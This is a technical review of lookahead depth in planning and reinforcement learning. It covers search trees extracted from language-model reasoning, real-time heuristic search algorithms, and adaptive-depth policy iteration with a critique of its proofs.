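Commercial systems also vary how much they reason, but Kim and colleagues describe the routing in proprietary models as opaque. Other systems let the user choose, as Anthropic's Claude 3.7 did in 2025 with an adjustable reasoning budget.

### How much of the reasoning is lookahead

A language model's reasoning about a board game often includes possible moves and replies, so researchers can check how far ahead the model looks. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had 27 language models play the version of four-in-a-row that van Opheusden and colleagues had used with people. They studied the 14 models whose full reasoning was available, and used GPT-5 to turn 9,696 reasoning traces into search trees.

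The deepest line in a language model's tree averaged 1.78 plies, compared with 4 to 6 for people. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the human figure comes from a model fitted to people's moves and the other counts only moves that the language model wrote down. Language models that considered more first moves won more often. Depth made no measurable difference after accounting for the number of first moves, but with so few models, the analysis could easily have missed a moderate effect. GPT-OSS-120B had larger trees and won more at high reasoning effort than at medium effort, so the extra tokens did produce useful search.

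Chen and colleagues also tested which parts of the trees affected the chosen move. A formula that scores only the positions right after each first move predicted every model's choices better than minimax over the whole tree. When only one of the two methods predicted the move correctly, it was the formula 1,236 times and minimax 512 times. Removing paragraphs from the reasoning also indicated that the moves depended mostly on the shallow parts. They studied open models from 2025, and newer or proprietary models may make more use of deep lines.

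A model can also write incorrect lookahead and still choose a good move. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) gives two examples from a model trained on a game on a 3 × 3 board. In one, the model says that a board with six empty squares has only one, but still picks an optimal move. In the other, it claims to force a win because the opponent will have to block on a square that is already occupied. If the game follows the ordinary rules of noughts and crosses, that position is lost, since the opponent has two ways to complete a line. Every move is then optimal, so the second example is weak evidence of skill.

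### Deciding when to plan

A language model that acts over many steps can also choose when to plan. *Learning When to Plan* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2025) defines the benefit of a new plan as the expected improvement in future reward over keeping the old one. It weighs this benefit against the tokens and time that planning uses, and the instability that comes from changing plans too often. The main test is Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft. At each step the model either writes a new plan and acts, or just acts.

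| Model | Training | When it plans | Reward | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 70 billion parameters | none | never | 0.343 | 560 |
| Llama, 70 billion parameters | none | every 4 steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| Llama, 70 billion parameters | none | every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | examples, then reward | never | 0.298 | 878 |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | reward only | its own choice | 0.210 | 10,819 |
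| Llama, 8 billion parameters | examples, then reward | its own choice | 0.387 | 1,714 |

Planning at every step was hardly better than never planning. In a second test, where agents had to navigate a graph they could only partly see, those that planned at every step doubled back the most. Telling the untrained models to plan only when necessary didn't work, because they tended to plan either always or never. The smaller model learned to choose when to plan only after fine-tuning on 1,024 games that the larger one had played with plans.

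The trained model matched the larger model's best result with 85% fewer tokens. But the table has no trained model that plans at a fixed interval, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from choosing the right moments to plan and how much from planning moderately often. A language model judged that the agent completed 20% of its plans within 15 steps, replaced another 41% for a good reason, and did neither with the remaining 39%.

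Paglieri and colleagues also tried penalizing the agent for each token of planning. It planned less often and more briefly, but its score hardly changed. They suggest that with enough training, the model's weights do part of what written plans did before.

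## How lookahead depth and value learning affect each other

An agent can learn what lies many steps ahead through one deep search before it moves, or through shallow searches over repeated visits. With shallow searches, each update passes the information back by about one state. An agent therefore needs less depth when its stored values are accurate, and can manage with worse values when it searches deeply.

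### One deep search or many shallow ones

In the eight-state example, this exchange is clearest at A. With the initial values, the agent needs to search four steps deep there, because B and E both look three moves from the goal although B is really five moves away. An agent that arrives from D can avoid that search if it uses the depths that are optimal for the initial values: 1 in D, 2 in C and 3 in B. Its search in B raises B's value from 3 to 5, so at A it needs only one step of search to compare 1 + 5 = 6 for B with 1 + 3 = 4 for E and pick E. The whole path takes seven moves and 13 expansions, compared with 19 expansions if the agent still searches four steps deep at A.

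Learning matters more if the agent makes the same trip repeatedly. For example, we can compare two LRTA* agents that always start at A and break ties towards D.

| Agent | First trip | Each later trip |
|---|---|---|
| Depth 4 at A, depth 1 elsewhere | 4 moves, 10 expansions | 4 moves, 10 expansions |
| Depth 1 everywhere | 16 moves, 16 expansions | 4 moves, 4 expansions |

The first agent never improves. Its deep search gives A a value of 4, which is the value A already had, and LRTA* stores nothing else from the search, so the agent has to repeat it on every trip. The second agent wanders through the dead end once, but afterwards the stored values of B, C and D are their true costs, and one step of search is enough everywhere.

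Planning speed v is the number of states the agent can consider during one unit of travel. The second agent has the lower total after n trips if n is greater than 2 + 2v, so at v = 4 it has the lower total from the eleventh trip on. Deep search is therefore better for an agent that plans quickly or makes the trip only a few times. Stored values apply to only one goal, so an agent that gets a new goal on every trip has little time to benefit from learning.

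### How much each search leaves behind

The first agent's search at A covered the whole dead end, so it had enough information to correct B, C and D, but LRTA* discarded it. Other algorithms keep more. LSS-LRTA* gives each expanded state the cost of its cheapest way out of the searched area plus the heuristic value at that exit. Computing these costs takes a second pass through the area, working inwards from the frontier. Real-Time Adaptive A* (RTAA*) avoids the second pass. If s̄ is the state that the search would have expanded next, RTAA* sets

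$$h(s) = g(\bar s) + h(\bar s) - g(s)$$

for every expanded state s. This never overestimates if the heuristic is consistent. The trip from the agent's position to the goal costs at least g(s̄) + h(s̄), and a trip through s can't be cheaper, so what remains after reaching s costs at least the difference.

The table shows what four algorithms store after one search on the eight-state map.

| Algorithm | Search from D that expands D, C, B and A | Search from A that expands every state except G |
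|---|---|---|
| LRTA* | D = 7 | no change |
| γ-Trap, w = 1 | D = 7 | no change, because it stops at depth 1 |
| RTAA* | D = 7, C = 6, B = 5 | no change |
| LSS-LRTA* | D = 7, C = 6, B = 5 | D = 7, C = 6, B = 5 |

From D, RTAA*'s fast update is as good as LSS-LRTA*'s more thorough one. From A, g + h is 4 in every state, so RTAA* leaves B's value at 4 − 1 = 3. LSS-LRTA* computes values that reflect that the only way from D to the goal leads back through A, and its next trip from A needs only one step of search.

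Koenig and Likhachev compared RTAA* with Koenig's 2004 version of LRTA* in 2,500 random mazes, where the agent discovered walls only when it stood next to them. That version of LRTA* uses the same update as LSS-LRTA*.

| Expansions per search | Moves, RTAA* | Moves, thorough update | Total expansions, RTAA* | Total search time, RTAA* | Total search time, thorough update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
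| 1 | 248,538 | 248,538 | 248,538 | 49 ms | 67 ms |
| 17 | 33,853 | 30,470 | 85,866 | 22 ms | 29 ms |
| 33 | 22,022 | 20,016 | 96,840 | 28 ms | 41 ms |
| 89 | 12,078 | 11,325 | 172,167 | 55 ms | 87 ms |

Larger searches always shortened the path, but total computation was lowest at a moderate size. With one expansion per search, the agent spends its time filling in depressions. With 89 expansions, the extra search per move outweighs the savings from making fewer moves. This is partly because a large search plans routes through walls the agent hasn't seen yet. When Kochvi and Ruml (2018), in *Does Fast Beat Thorough?*, repeated the test with mazes the agent knew in advance, larger searches kept reducing the total number of expansions.

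LSS-LRTA*'s more thorough update gave shorter paths than RTAA*'s for the same number of expansions but took longer. With a limit of 20 microseconds per search, RTAA* could expand 67 states and LSS-LRTA* 43, and LSS-LRTA*'s paths were 23% longer. Kochvi and Ruml found that neither algorithm was better overall across 16 benchmarks. RTAA* did well when the heuristic was already accurate or the searches were large. LSS-LRTA* did well when the heuristic was poor or the searches were small, for example on random maps where 40% of the cells were blocked. Kochvi and Ruml suggest that in mazes a larger search makes up for RTAA*'s weaker learning.

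Updating values less often saves memory. γ-Trap updates a value only when it is stuck and then steps back, which tends to take it to states whose values it has already stored. In Bulitko and Lee's 8-puzzle tests at depth 1, the agent that stepped back after every update stored 728 values before its route settled, compared with 25,206 for LRTA*, but its first trip was five times as long. Deeper search also saves memory. Their agent searches to depth d and then makes d moves before searching again, so its stored values lie d moves apart. On the game maps, the setting that used the least memory combined the deepest search they tried, 10, with stepping back after every update.

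### Why depth shrinks errors in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, deeper search reduces the effect of errors in stored values at an exact rate, because d-step lookahead multiplies the stored value it reads by γ^d. Suppose the model is correct and no stored value is wrong by more than e. The stored value is then the only source of error, so the estimated total for any plan is wrong by at most γ^d × e. The best estimated total and the best true total therefore also differ by at most γ^d × e.

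If the agent updates every state in this way, each round multiplies the largest error by at most the contraction factor κ = γ^d. With γ = 0.9, κ is 0.9 at depth 1, 0.59 at depth 5 and 0.35 at depth 10. Reducing the largest error to a hundredth of its initial value therefore takes at most 44 rounds at depth 1, 9 at depth 5 and 5 at depth 10.

One round of value updates at depth 10 gives exactly the same values as ten rounds at depth 1, but it doesn't necessarily take less computation, because building a separate search tree for every state repeats much of the work. Depth helps most when an agent can't update every state. An agent that moves through the world one state at a time can search to depth 10 and get the benefit of ten rounds at its current state without visiting the states in between.

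### Searching deeply but learning from old values

An agent can lose this benefit by using the search only to choose its actions. In a common form of policy iteration, the agent alternates between choosing a policy by d-step lookahead and updating its values. To update them, it follows the policy for m steps and adds the rewards to the old stored value of the state it reaches. The search has already computed better values for the states next to the root (the agent's current state), but this scheme discards them.

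Efroni, Dalal and colleagues (2018), in *How to Combine Tree-Search Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the largest error can then grow. They bound it by γ^m + γ^d times the old error, which can be more than 1, and give an example that reaches the bound. Here is that example with γ = 0.9, d = 2 and m = 1. From the start, the agent can go up or right:

- Going up pays 1 and leads to a state that pays 1 at every step from then on, so it is truly worth 10.
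- Going right pays 1.9 and leads to state X, from which the agent can earn nothing more, so it is truly worth 1.9.

The stored value of X is −10, which is far too low, and all other stored values are 0. A two-step search gives 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 for going up. It also gives 1.9 for going right, because the agent can leave X at once for a state with value 0. Suppose the agent breaks the tie by going right.

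The agent now updates the start from the stored value of X and gets 1.9 + 0.9 × (−10) = −7.1. The true value is 10, so the error has grown from 10 to 17.1. But the search had already computed a value of 0 for X. With that value, the update gives 1.9 and the error falls to 8.1, which is γ² times the original error of 10.

This is the remedy that Efroni and colleagues propose. The agent keeps the values that the search computes for the root's neighbours, or for the root itself, and learns from those. The guarantee is then γ^d again, whatever m is. They also show how depth limits the damage from noise. If each update adds an error of up to ε and the search itself is exact, the eventual policy loses at most

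$$\frac{2\gamma^d\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma^d)}$$

compared with the best policy. With γ = 0.9, this is 180ε at depth 1, 29ε at depth 5 and 11ε at depth 10.

In tests on small grids, the uncorrected method needed up to about ten times as many simulated steps as the corrected one at depths above 1. The gap narrowed as m grew, because the old value then counts for less. The uncorrected method found the right values in the tests without noise. Efroni and colleagues proved that a round of updates can make its values worse, but not that it ever fails to converge.

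They suggest that AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program that learned by playing against itself, could improve by learning from its search values. But such programs learn from the final result of each game, which corresponds to a very large m, so the gain may be small. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) describes a recent chess program that learns mainly from final results but mixes a small share of the searched value into the target.

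### Values learned without search can mislead it

Stored values are most accurate in states that the agent visited often while it was learning, but a search may use values from states it rarely visited. Search can then lower an agent's score. *Improve Agents without Retraining* (Hallak, Dalal and colleagues, 2021) added search before each action to Rainbow agents that had learned to play Atari games without it. The search used the game emulator itself, so every simulated step was correct. Scores fell in many games, sometimes to the level of random play, and the drop was largest at depth 1.

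In one Breakout position, the ball was falling and the agent's own estimates correctly favoured moving left, but a one-step search moved right. The agent had almost always moved left in such positions, so it had a realistic value for the state that followed, which was low because the agent was about to lose the ball. It had rarely seen the states that follow the other moves and overestimated their values, which led the search to move right. Overall, the one-step search chose the same action as the original agent in only 18% of states in Breakout and 2% in Frostbite.

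Even errors that average to zero cause this problem, because the search takes the highest estimate. Suppose the agent's usual action is worth 10 and three alternatives are worth 9 each. If the estimates for the alternatives have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2, the highest of the three estimates is 10.7 on average, so the search often prefers a worse action. A deeper search uses a larger number of uncertain values, but it also replaces more of each estimate with exact rewards.

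Hallak and colleagues correct for this with a penalty on every action except the one the original agent would take. The penalty depends on how much a one-step search changes each action's value, which can be read from the search without extra computation. With the penalty, scores rose steadily with depth. At depth 4 they were more than twice as high as without search, and about five times as high in Beam Rider. Hallak and colleagues chose the constant that scales the penalty by trying several values, so an untuned version might do less well.

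Training with the search from the start avoids the mismatch, because the agent then learns in the states where the search leads it. The next table gives scores after two days of training on the same hardware. Hallak and colleagues added search to DQN, a simpler method than Rainbow.

| Game | DQN without search | Rainbow without search | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
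| Asteroids | 1,664 | 1,594 | 2,093 | 2,613 | 4,794 | 17,929 |
| Breakout | 377 | 327 | 385 | 581 | 420 | 620 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,398 | 3,600 | 1,644 | 2,923 | 3,498 | 4,021 |
| Space Invaders | 1,132 | 2,162 | 675 | 1,602 | 2,132 | 2,550 |
| Video Pinball | 163,720 | 641,235 | 229,129 | 244,052 | 442,347 | 345,742 |

Deeper searches left time for fewer training steps, but depth 4 still gave the best score in four of the five games. The comparison with agents that did not search is less fair, because those agents had no access to the emulator. In pathfinding, the mismatch can instead favor shallow searches, which benefit more than deep ones from stored values that a real-time agent has corrected. One way to address the mismatch is to train a separate value network for each depth, as the next section describes.

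### Fewer visits for more computation

A second paper by Efroni and colleagues, *Online Planning with Lookahead Policies*, calculates how much deeper search can reduce the experience an agent needs. The agent knows the model and plays episodes of H steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. It stores values only for every d-th time step and always searches as far as the next time step with stored values. With H = 6 and d = 3, its search depths are 3, 2, 1, 3, 2, 1, so the depth depends on the time step and not on the difficulty of the state.

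Over all episodes together, with probability at least 1 − p, the agent loses at most

$$9\,S\,\frac{H(H-d)}{d}\,\ln\frac{3}{p}$$

in reward compared with the best policy, where S is the number of states. The limit doesn't grow with the number of episodes. For H = 12, the factor (H − d)/d is 11 at depth 1, 5 at depth 2, 2 at depth 4 and 0 at depth 12, where the agent searches to the end of the episode and has nothing to learn. The agent also stores only about 1/d as many values. In return, each search takes more computation.

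A deeper search also reduces the effect of errors in the stored values. If each update is wrong by up to ε, the lasting loss per episode is at most 2Hε/d, which for H = 12 is 24ε at depth 1 and 6ε at depth 4. Searching deeper doesn't lower the limit for errors in the model. If the transition probabilities are off by up to ε for each state and action, the lasting loss is at most H(H − 1)ε, or 132ε, at every depth. A deeper search uses fewer stored values but relies more on the model. These are all upper limits, and the paper has no experiments, so they don't guarantee that a deeper agent learns faster on a particular problem.

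### Training compute against search compute

In board games, researchers can directly measure how training and search trade off, because more of either makes a program stronger. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue relied on search and examined over 100 million positions per second. DeepMind's AlphaGo combined search with trained neural networks and reached superhuman strength in Go while examining far fewer positions. Training did not make search unnecessary, though. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that AlphaGo Zero's network was much weaker without search.

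In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how training compute trades off against search compute in Hex, a game in which two players each try to connect opposite sides of a board. He trained about 200 networks of different sizes with AlphaZero's method, using searches of 64 positions per move, and saved 2,800 versions during training. He then had versions trained on a 9 × 9 board play with searches of between 1 and 512 positions. With ten times as much training compute, a network could reach the same playing strength with about 15 times less search compute, until the search was down to a single position.

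Whether more training or more search uses less total computation depends on how many moves the agent plays, because it trains once but searches on every move. Suppose training takes T units of computation and each move takes u. At the 15-to-10 rate, training ten times as long adds 9T once and saves 14/15 of u per move, so it reduces total computation after about 9.6 × T/u moves. Jones was surprised that the exchange was so close to even, since he had expected search to take much less computation than training. He suggests that search only has to improve play in one position, while training has to improve it in all of them.

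The rate comes from one small game, which Jones's best networks played perfectly after about three hours of training on a single graphics card. It may be quite different in other games. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that strength also rises steadily with the logarithm of training compute in Connect Four and Pentago, but it cites only Jones on trading training compute for search. A larger network also takes longer to evaluate each position, so a smaller one can be preferable when each move has a time limit, as *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) notes.

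Newer chess results show how much search adds to a fixed amount of training. Braun trained a network with 6.3 million parameters for 2.5 days on eight graphics cards, then tested it with different amounts of search. On the Elo rating scale, a player with a 400-point lead scores about ten points in eleven games.

| Searches per move | Elo | Gain over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1,658 | – |
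| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

Each tenfold increase in search added less than the one before. Part of the decline may come from running several searches in parallel at the two largest settings, since each starts without the results of the others. The test used only one network, so it doesn't show how much extra training would replace a given amount of search.

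Search also uses part of the training budget, because the program learns from its own searched games. Braun raised the search from 300 to 800 visits per move as the network improved. Very short searches mostly repeat the network's first preference and teach it little, while very long ones produce too few positions to learn from.

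## Adaptive lookahead in policy iteration and deep Q-learning

Searching d steps ahead in every state multiplies the largest error by at most γ^d per round, but usually only a few states need that depth. Rosenberg and colleagues used this observation to build a method that sets the depth separately for each state while the agent is still learning its values. They posted the work in January 2022 and published it at the AAAI conference in 2023.

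### Policy iteration

The method extends policy iteration, which Ronald Howard published in 1960. Policy iteration needs a model of the problem. It starts from any policy and repeats two steps until no action changes:

1. Evaluation: compute the value of every state under the current policy.
2. Improvement: in every state, search d steps ahead, read these values at the frontier, and switch to the action with the highest total.

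Standard policy iteration uses a lookahead depth of d = 1. On the eight-state map, suppose each move costs 1, γ is 0.9, and the starting policy moves every state towards D and D to C. The agent never reaches G, so every state except G has a value of −10. In the first round only I switches, because only I can reach G in one step. If the agent keeps its old action when there is a tie, F switches in the second round, then E, A, B and C switch one per round, so the policy is optimal after six rounds. With d = 2, two states switch in each round, and three rounds are enough.

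### The chain example

Rosenberg and colleagues use a longer row of the same kind. In each state the agent can go on to the next state or quit, and the only reward comes from going on in the last state. The starting policy quits everywhere. With one step of search, the value of the reward moves back one state per round, so a row of n states takes n rounds, compared with n/d rounds for d steps of search.

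Most of this search changes nothing. With d = 10, the ten states nearest the corrected part of the row switch in each round. The nearest needs one step of search, the next needs two, and so on up to ten. In all the other states, ten steps are too few to reach anything of value. The agent would therefore make the same progress if it searched only as far as needed in those ten states and one step ahead everywhere else.

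Each state offers two actions, so a full search to depth d takes about 2^d units of computation. The table gives the totals for a row of 1,000 states.

| Search depth | Rounds | Units per round | Total units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 everywhere | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000,000 |
| 2 everywhere | 500 | 4,000 | 2,000,000 |
| 10 everywhere | 100 | 1,024,000 | 102,400,000 |
| 2 to 10 in one state each, 1 elsewhere | 100 | 4,044 | 404,400 |

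Per round, the adaptive search needs about 253 times less computation than searching ten steps ahead everywhere. But a fixed depth of ten is a poor choice on this problem, since depths 1 and 2 need far less computation in total. Compared with those depths, the adaptive search reduces computation about fivefold.

The 2^d figure also overstates the work. If the agent works backwards through the reachable states, as Efroni and colleagues do, a ten-step search on this row covers only ten states with two actions each. Searching to depth 10 everywhere then takes 20,000 units per round and the adaptive search takes 2,108, so the saving per round falls to about 9.5-fold. The exponential gap appears only where different action sequences lead to different states, as they mostly do in a large game tree.

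### Two rules for choosing the states

The states that need deeper search are easy to find in the row because the reward's location is known. In general, Rosenberg and colleagues look for the states where a one-step search leaves the largest error, because the guarantee for a round depends on the largest error in any state. Suppose the largest error is 10, and a round removes the error completely in 999 of 1,000 states but only reduces it to 9 in the last one. The guaranteed factor is then 0.9, and deeper search in the other 999 states would not improve it.

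Their threshold version, TLPI, starts from a contraction factor κ that the user wants to achieve in every round. The depth d_κ is the smallest depth at which γ^d is no larger than κ. Each round goes as follows:

1. Evaluate the policy, and find the largest distance M between a state's value and its optimal value.
2. Search one step ahead in every state.
3. Wherever the result is still more than κM away from the optimal value, search d_κ steps ahead.
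4. Switch every state to the action with the highest total in its deepest search.

With γ = 0.9, κ = 0.9³ = 0.729 and M = 10, the limit is 7.29. A state whose value is still 8 away from optimal after one step gets a three-step search, but a state whose value is 7 away does not.

The quantile version, QLPI, instead lets the user set the share of states that may be searched to each depth. After the one-step search, the algorithm ranks the states by their remaining distance from the optimal value and searches two steps ahead from the furthest ones, up to the allotted share. It then ranks the states again for depth 3, and so on.

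The threshold version fixes the progress per round and lets the computation vary, while the quantile version does the reverse. On the row of 1,000 states, the quantile version with a budget of one state for each depth from 2 to 10 picks exactly the right states and uses the 4,044 units shown in the table. The threshold version with κ = γ^10 uses only depths 1 and 10. It searches ten steps ahead in at most ten states and uses at most 12,240 units per round.

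### The two theorems

Let S be the number of states and A the number of actions in each. Both theorems limit the number of rounds to about

$$\frac{S(A-1)\,\ln\frac{1}{1-\gamma}}{\ln\frac{1}{\kappa}}$$

For the threshold version, κ is the factor the user chose. Rosenberg and colleagues state that limit in terms of d_κ − 1, which is slightly looser. For the quantile version, κ is the worst factor any round achieved, so the user learns it only after the run.

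The theorems also limit the computation per round. Writing c(d) for the computation in one d-step search, the limits are

$$S\,\big[c(1) + \theta\, c(d_\kappa)\big] \quad\text{and}\quad S\sum_{d}\theta_d\, c(d)$$

In the threshold version, θ is the largest share of states that needed the deep search in any round. In the quantile version, θ_d is the share of states the user allotted to depth d. Ordinary policy iteration at a fixed depth d needs S × c(d).

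The limit on rounds follows an argument by Bruno Scherrer. If every round shrinks the largest error to at most κ times its previous size, then after enough rounds at least one wrong action has permanently disappeared from the policy. With γ = 0.9, this takes at most 22 rounds at depth 1 and 3 at depth 10. There are at most S(A − 1) wrong actions, so the process ends. For the row of 1,000 states, the formula gives limits of about 21,900 rounds at depth 1 and 2,200 at depth 10, while the actual numbers are 1,000 and 100. Both limits are about 22 times too high, so the ratio between them is still about right.

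The proof in Rosenberg and colleagues' preprint has a gap when d_κ is 3 or more. A deep search assumes that the agent will follow the best plan after its first move. But the agent may choose its action in the next state with a one-step search, and then it does not follow the plan. The proof assumes this never matters.

An example shows that it can. Let γ = 0.9 and κ = 0.729, and let the largest error in any state be 100, so the limit is 72.9. In state s, the agent can stop and collect 60, move to state x, or take a long path worth 135.6. In x, it can stop and collect 0.5, or move to a state where it could collect 80 but the current policy collects nothing.

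| State | Optimal value | Value after one-step search | Distance | Depth of search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s | 135.6 | 60 | 75.6 | 3 |
| x | 72 | 0.5 | 71.5 | 1 |

Looking three steps ahead from s, the agent finds the 80 behind x, which is worth 64.8 after discounting. Suppose the road looks worth only 62.7, because its far end is the state with the error of 100. The agent then switches to x in s. But from x it searches only one step ahead, using the old value of 0 for the next state, so it stops in x and collects 0.5. The value of s falls from 60 to 0.45, and its error rises to 135.1, above the largest error before the round.

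The example shows that a round can increase the largest error, contrary to the proof. It doesn't show that the method fails to converge, because the next round corrects everything if the road's other states already lead to its end. The proof for the quantile version uses the same argument and has the same gap. The argument holds at depth 2, because the second step of the plan is then exactly the one-step choice at the next state.

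### Needing an estimate of the answer

Both rules compare each state's value with its optimal value, which policy iteration is supposed to find. An agent that knew the optimal values could act on them with one step of search and would not need policy iteration. The preprint calls knowing these values "clearly a strong assumption" and then replaces them with an approximation.

Rosenberg and colleagues argue that the approximation may be quite inaccurate as long as it leads to deep searches in the right states. It could come from a coarser version of the problem, an agent trained on similar tasks, or a few rounds of ordinary policy iteration.

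In the threshold version, an approximation error of up to ε can make a state's distance look up to ε too small and the largest distance, M, look up to ε too large. To allow for both errors, the rule lowers its limit from κM to κM − (1 + κ)ε. In the example with M = 10 and κ = 0.729, an ε of 1 lowers the limit from 7.29 to 5.56, so more states get the deep search.

This correction weakens the theorem. Once the policy is optimal, M is at most ε, so the corrected limit is negative and every state gets the deep search. This happens in the last round at the latest, when the algorithm confirms that no action changes. The theorem's bound on computation per round depends on the largest share of states searched deeply in any round. That share is 100%, so the bound is no better than for a fixed depth. The earlier rounds can still take much less computation, but the theorem doesn't show how much less.

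The quantile version depends only on the order of the states. If the approximation moves no state by more than m places in the ranking, the user can enlarge each share by m states and keep the same limit on the number of rounds. In the row of 1,000 states, m = 10 would add at most 20,460 units to the 4,044 per round, and the total would still be far below the 1,024,000 for a full search at depth 10.

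Rosenberg and colleagues suggest getting such an approximation by merging states with similar optimal values into groups of m. But the ranking orders states by the distance between their optimal and current values. If many states are about equally far from their optimal values, small errors can move a state by much more than m places in the ranking, even when the groups are well separated.

### The maze

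The first experiment uses a 30 × 30 maze divided into four rooms with doors between them. The agent starts in the top left corner and earns 1 for reaching any of four goals and −1 for stepping into a trap. After reaching a goal, it continues from a random cell. The discount factor is 0.98. Rosenberg and colleagues count the simulator queries policy iteration needs to find the optimal values, and average over 10 runs.

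Among fixed depths from 1 to 7, an intermediate depth worked best. Depth 1 needed too many rounds, and large depths needed too many queries per round. In roughly 90% of the states, a one-step search shrank the error much more than the guaranteed factor of 0.98, so searching deeper there was mostly wasted.

| Method | Settings | Queries compared with the best fixed depth |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold version, exact optimal values | κ from γ² to γ⁷ | about the same at every setting |
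| Quantile version, exact optimal values | four budgets for depths 2, 4 and 8 | as good at every setting, significantly fewer at some |
| Quantile version, approximate optimal values | squares of 2 × 2 to 5 × 5 cells merged | as good at every setting |

The largest budget allowed searches of depth 2, 4 and 8 in 30%, 20% and 10% of the states, respectively. The smallest allowed them in 10%, 5% and 2%, which limited eight-step searches to 18 cells.

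The last row is the most convincing result because its method has no prior knowledge. The agent first solves the smaller maze of merged squares, and its total includes the queries used to do so. It did slightly worse than with the exact values but still matched a fixed depth that a designer could find only by trying all seven. Rosenberg and colleagues did not repeat this test with the threshold version, which is more sensitive. The maze also suits merging, since neighbouring cells in a room have similar values.

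So in the maze, the main benefit is that the settings hardly matter, which is useful but less than the chain example suggests. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open whether an adaptive depth can always beat the best fixed one.

### QL-DQN

For problems with too many states to list, Rosenberg and colleagues combined the quantile rule with DQN (deep Q-network). Q-learning estimates the value of each action in each state and trains each estimate towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. DQN stores these estimates in a neural network and trains it on past steps from a memory called the replay buffer. The combined method, QL-DQN, works as follows:

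1. Train an ordinary DQN agent without search for a million steps. Its values serve as the approximate optimal values.
2. In each state, search one level deep with a parallel simulator, and compare the best result with the approximate optimal value.
3. If the distance is small compared with the distances in the replay buffer, stop. Otherwise search one level deeper and compare again with the cut-off for that depth, until the search reaches the maximum depth.
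4. Take the first action on the path to the best frontier state.
5. Store the step in the replay buffer, together with the rewards on the path, the frontier state and the depth. In training, the target is the sum of those rewards plus the estimated value of the frontier state.

The agent needs a separate value estimate for each depth, because with a single one it failed to converge. The preprint explains that an agent searching to different depths in different states is in effect mixing several policies, and the values of one policy are wrong for another. The published paper adds that DQN's training makes its estimates consistent with each other but not true sums of future reward, so the estimates for two depths can each be internally consistent and still disagree. If the agent trains one depth's estimates on the other's, the errors can grow without limit. In QL-DQN, each depth has its own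 final layers and learns only from its own estimates, while all depths share the first layers of the network.

Rosenberg and colleagues compared QL-DQN with fixed depths of 0 (ordinary DQN), 1, 2 and 3 on Atari games, using five random seeds per game and the same training time.

| Game | QL-DQN compared with the best fixed depth |
|---|---|
| Video Pinball | better |
| Tutankham | better |
| Solaris | about equal |
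| Berzerk | about equal |

The comparison covers only four games and stops at depth 3. In earlier Atari experiments by Hallak and colleagues, depth 4 scored best in four of five games, so a deeper fixed search might have done better here too.

The rule for choosing the depth is also doubtful late in training. The reference agent plays without search, and the preprint notes that such agents perform worse than agents that search deeper. Suppose the reference values a state at 50, and QL-DQN raises its own estimate from 45 to 80 as it learns to play better. The distance between the two values grows from 5 to 30, so the rule may call for a deeper search just because the agent has overtaken its reference. The experiments also don't separate the benefit of picking the right states from the benefit of simply varying the depth. Comparing QL-DQN with an agent that picks the same depths at random would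 separate them.

### Whether it was the first

The preprint claims to be "the first to propose adaptive state-dependent lookahead". The published version drops that sentence from its list of contributions, but its discussion still describes the algorithms as the first for planning and learning that adapt the depth to the state and the current value estimate.

Earlier work contradicts both versions. Bulitko's γ-Trap (2004) already searched deeper wherever the agent's current learned values showed no progress. In 2007 and 2008, Bulitko and colleagues chose depths using features and tables. In control, *Optimized Look-Ahead Tree Policies* (2012) grew lookahead trees of uneven depth, using a function with adjustable parameters to decide where to expand each tree. The published paper cites no work on real-time search.

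Rosenberg and colleagues made a narrower contribution. They linked the search depth in each state to the convergence rate of policy iteration, allowed actions to have random outcomes, and combined adaptive depth with a neural network. However, γ-Trap needs no estimate of the optimal values.

### Later work

Few researchers have built on the method directly. The paper by Rosenberg and colleagues has six Scopus citations, according to Bar-Ilan University's record. Two later papers on fixed lookahead depths recommend adaptive depth as future work.

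Four of the same researchers worked on *SoftTreeMax* (Dalal, Hallak and colleagues, 2023), which added tree search to policy gradient methods. These methods adjust a policy directly instead of deriving it from learned values. The team trained agents with fixed depths from 1 to 8 on Atari games, limiting each level of the tree to 1,024 states from depth 3 on. The best depth varied by game. A deeper search made the training signal less noisy but left time for fewer training steps in the week allowed for each run. These results support choosing the depth for each game, but they don't show how much an agent would gain by varying it within a game.

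Protopapas and Barakat (2024), in *Policy Mirror Descent with Lookahead*, studied a form of policy iteration that shifts the policy gradually instead of switching it outright, which makes it more stable when the evaluation is noisy. On a 64 × 64 grid with γ = 0.99, deeper search needed fewer rounds and usually less time, and at depth 100 a single round was enough. In a harder test, intermediate depths did best. Protopapas and Barakat treat depth as a setting to tune and cite Rosenberg and colleagues' method as a promising way to select it.

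*Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Step Lookahead Information Via Adaptive Batching* (Merlis, 2026) studies agents that can see in advance what will actually happen over the next few steps, as when traffic information shows which roads are open. Search, by contrast, only works out what a model predicts. Finding the best policy with such advance information is too hard in general, so agents often use it in batches of a fixed length.

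Merlis shows that any fixed batch length can be exponentially worse than the optimum. In the example, the agent takes one step to reach the root of a tree with ℓ levels and A actions per state, where each final action gives a reward of 1 with probability A^(−ℓ). With two actions and ten levels, an agent that sees all the tree's rewards from the root gets a reward at least 63% of the time. An agent with a fixed batch length gets at most 0.0625 on average, because its batches don't line up with the root. An agent can avoid this misalignment by looking one step ahead at the start and ten at the root. Merlis also gives an efficient way to compute the best batch length for every state, and an algorithm that learns it in an unknown environment.

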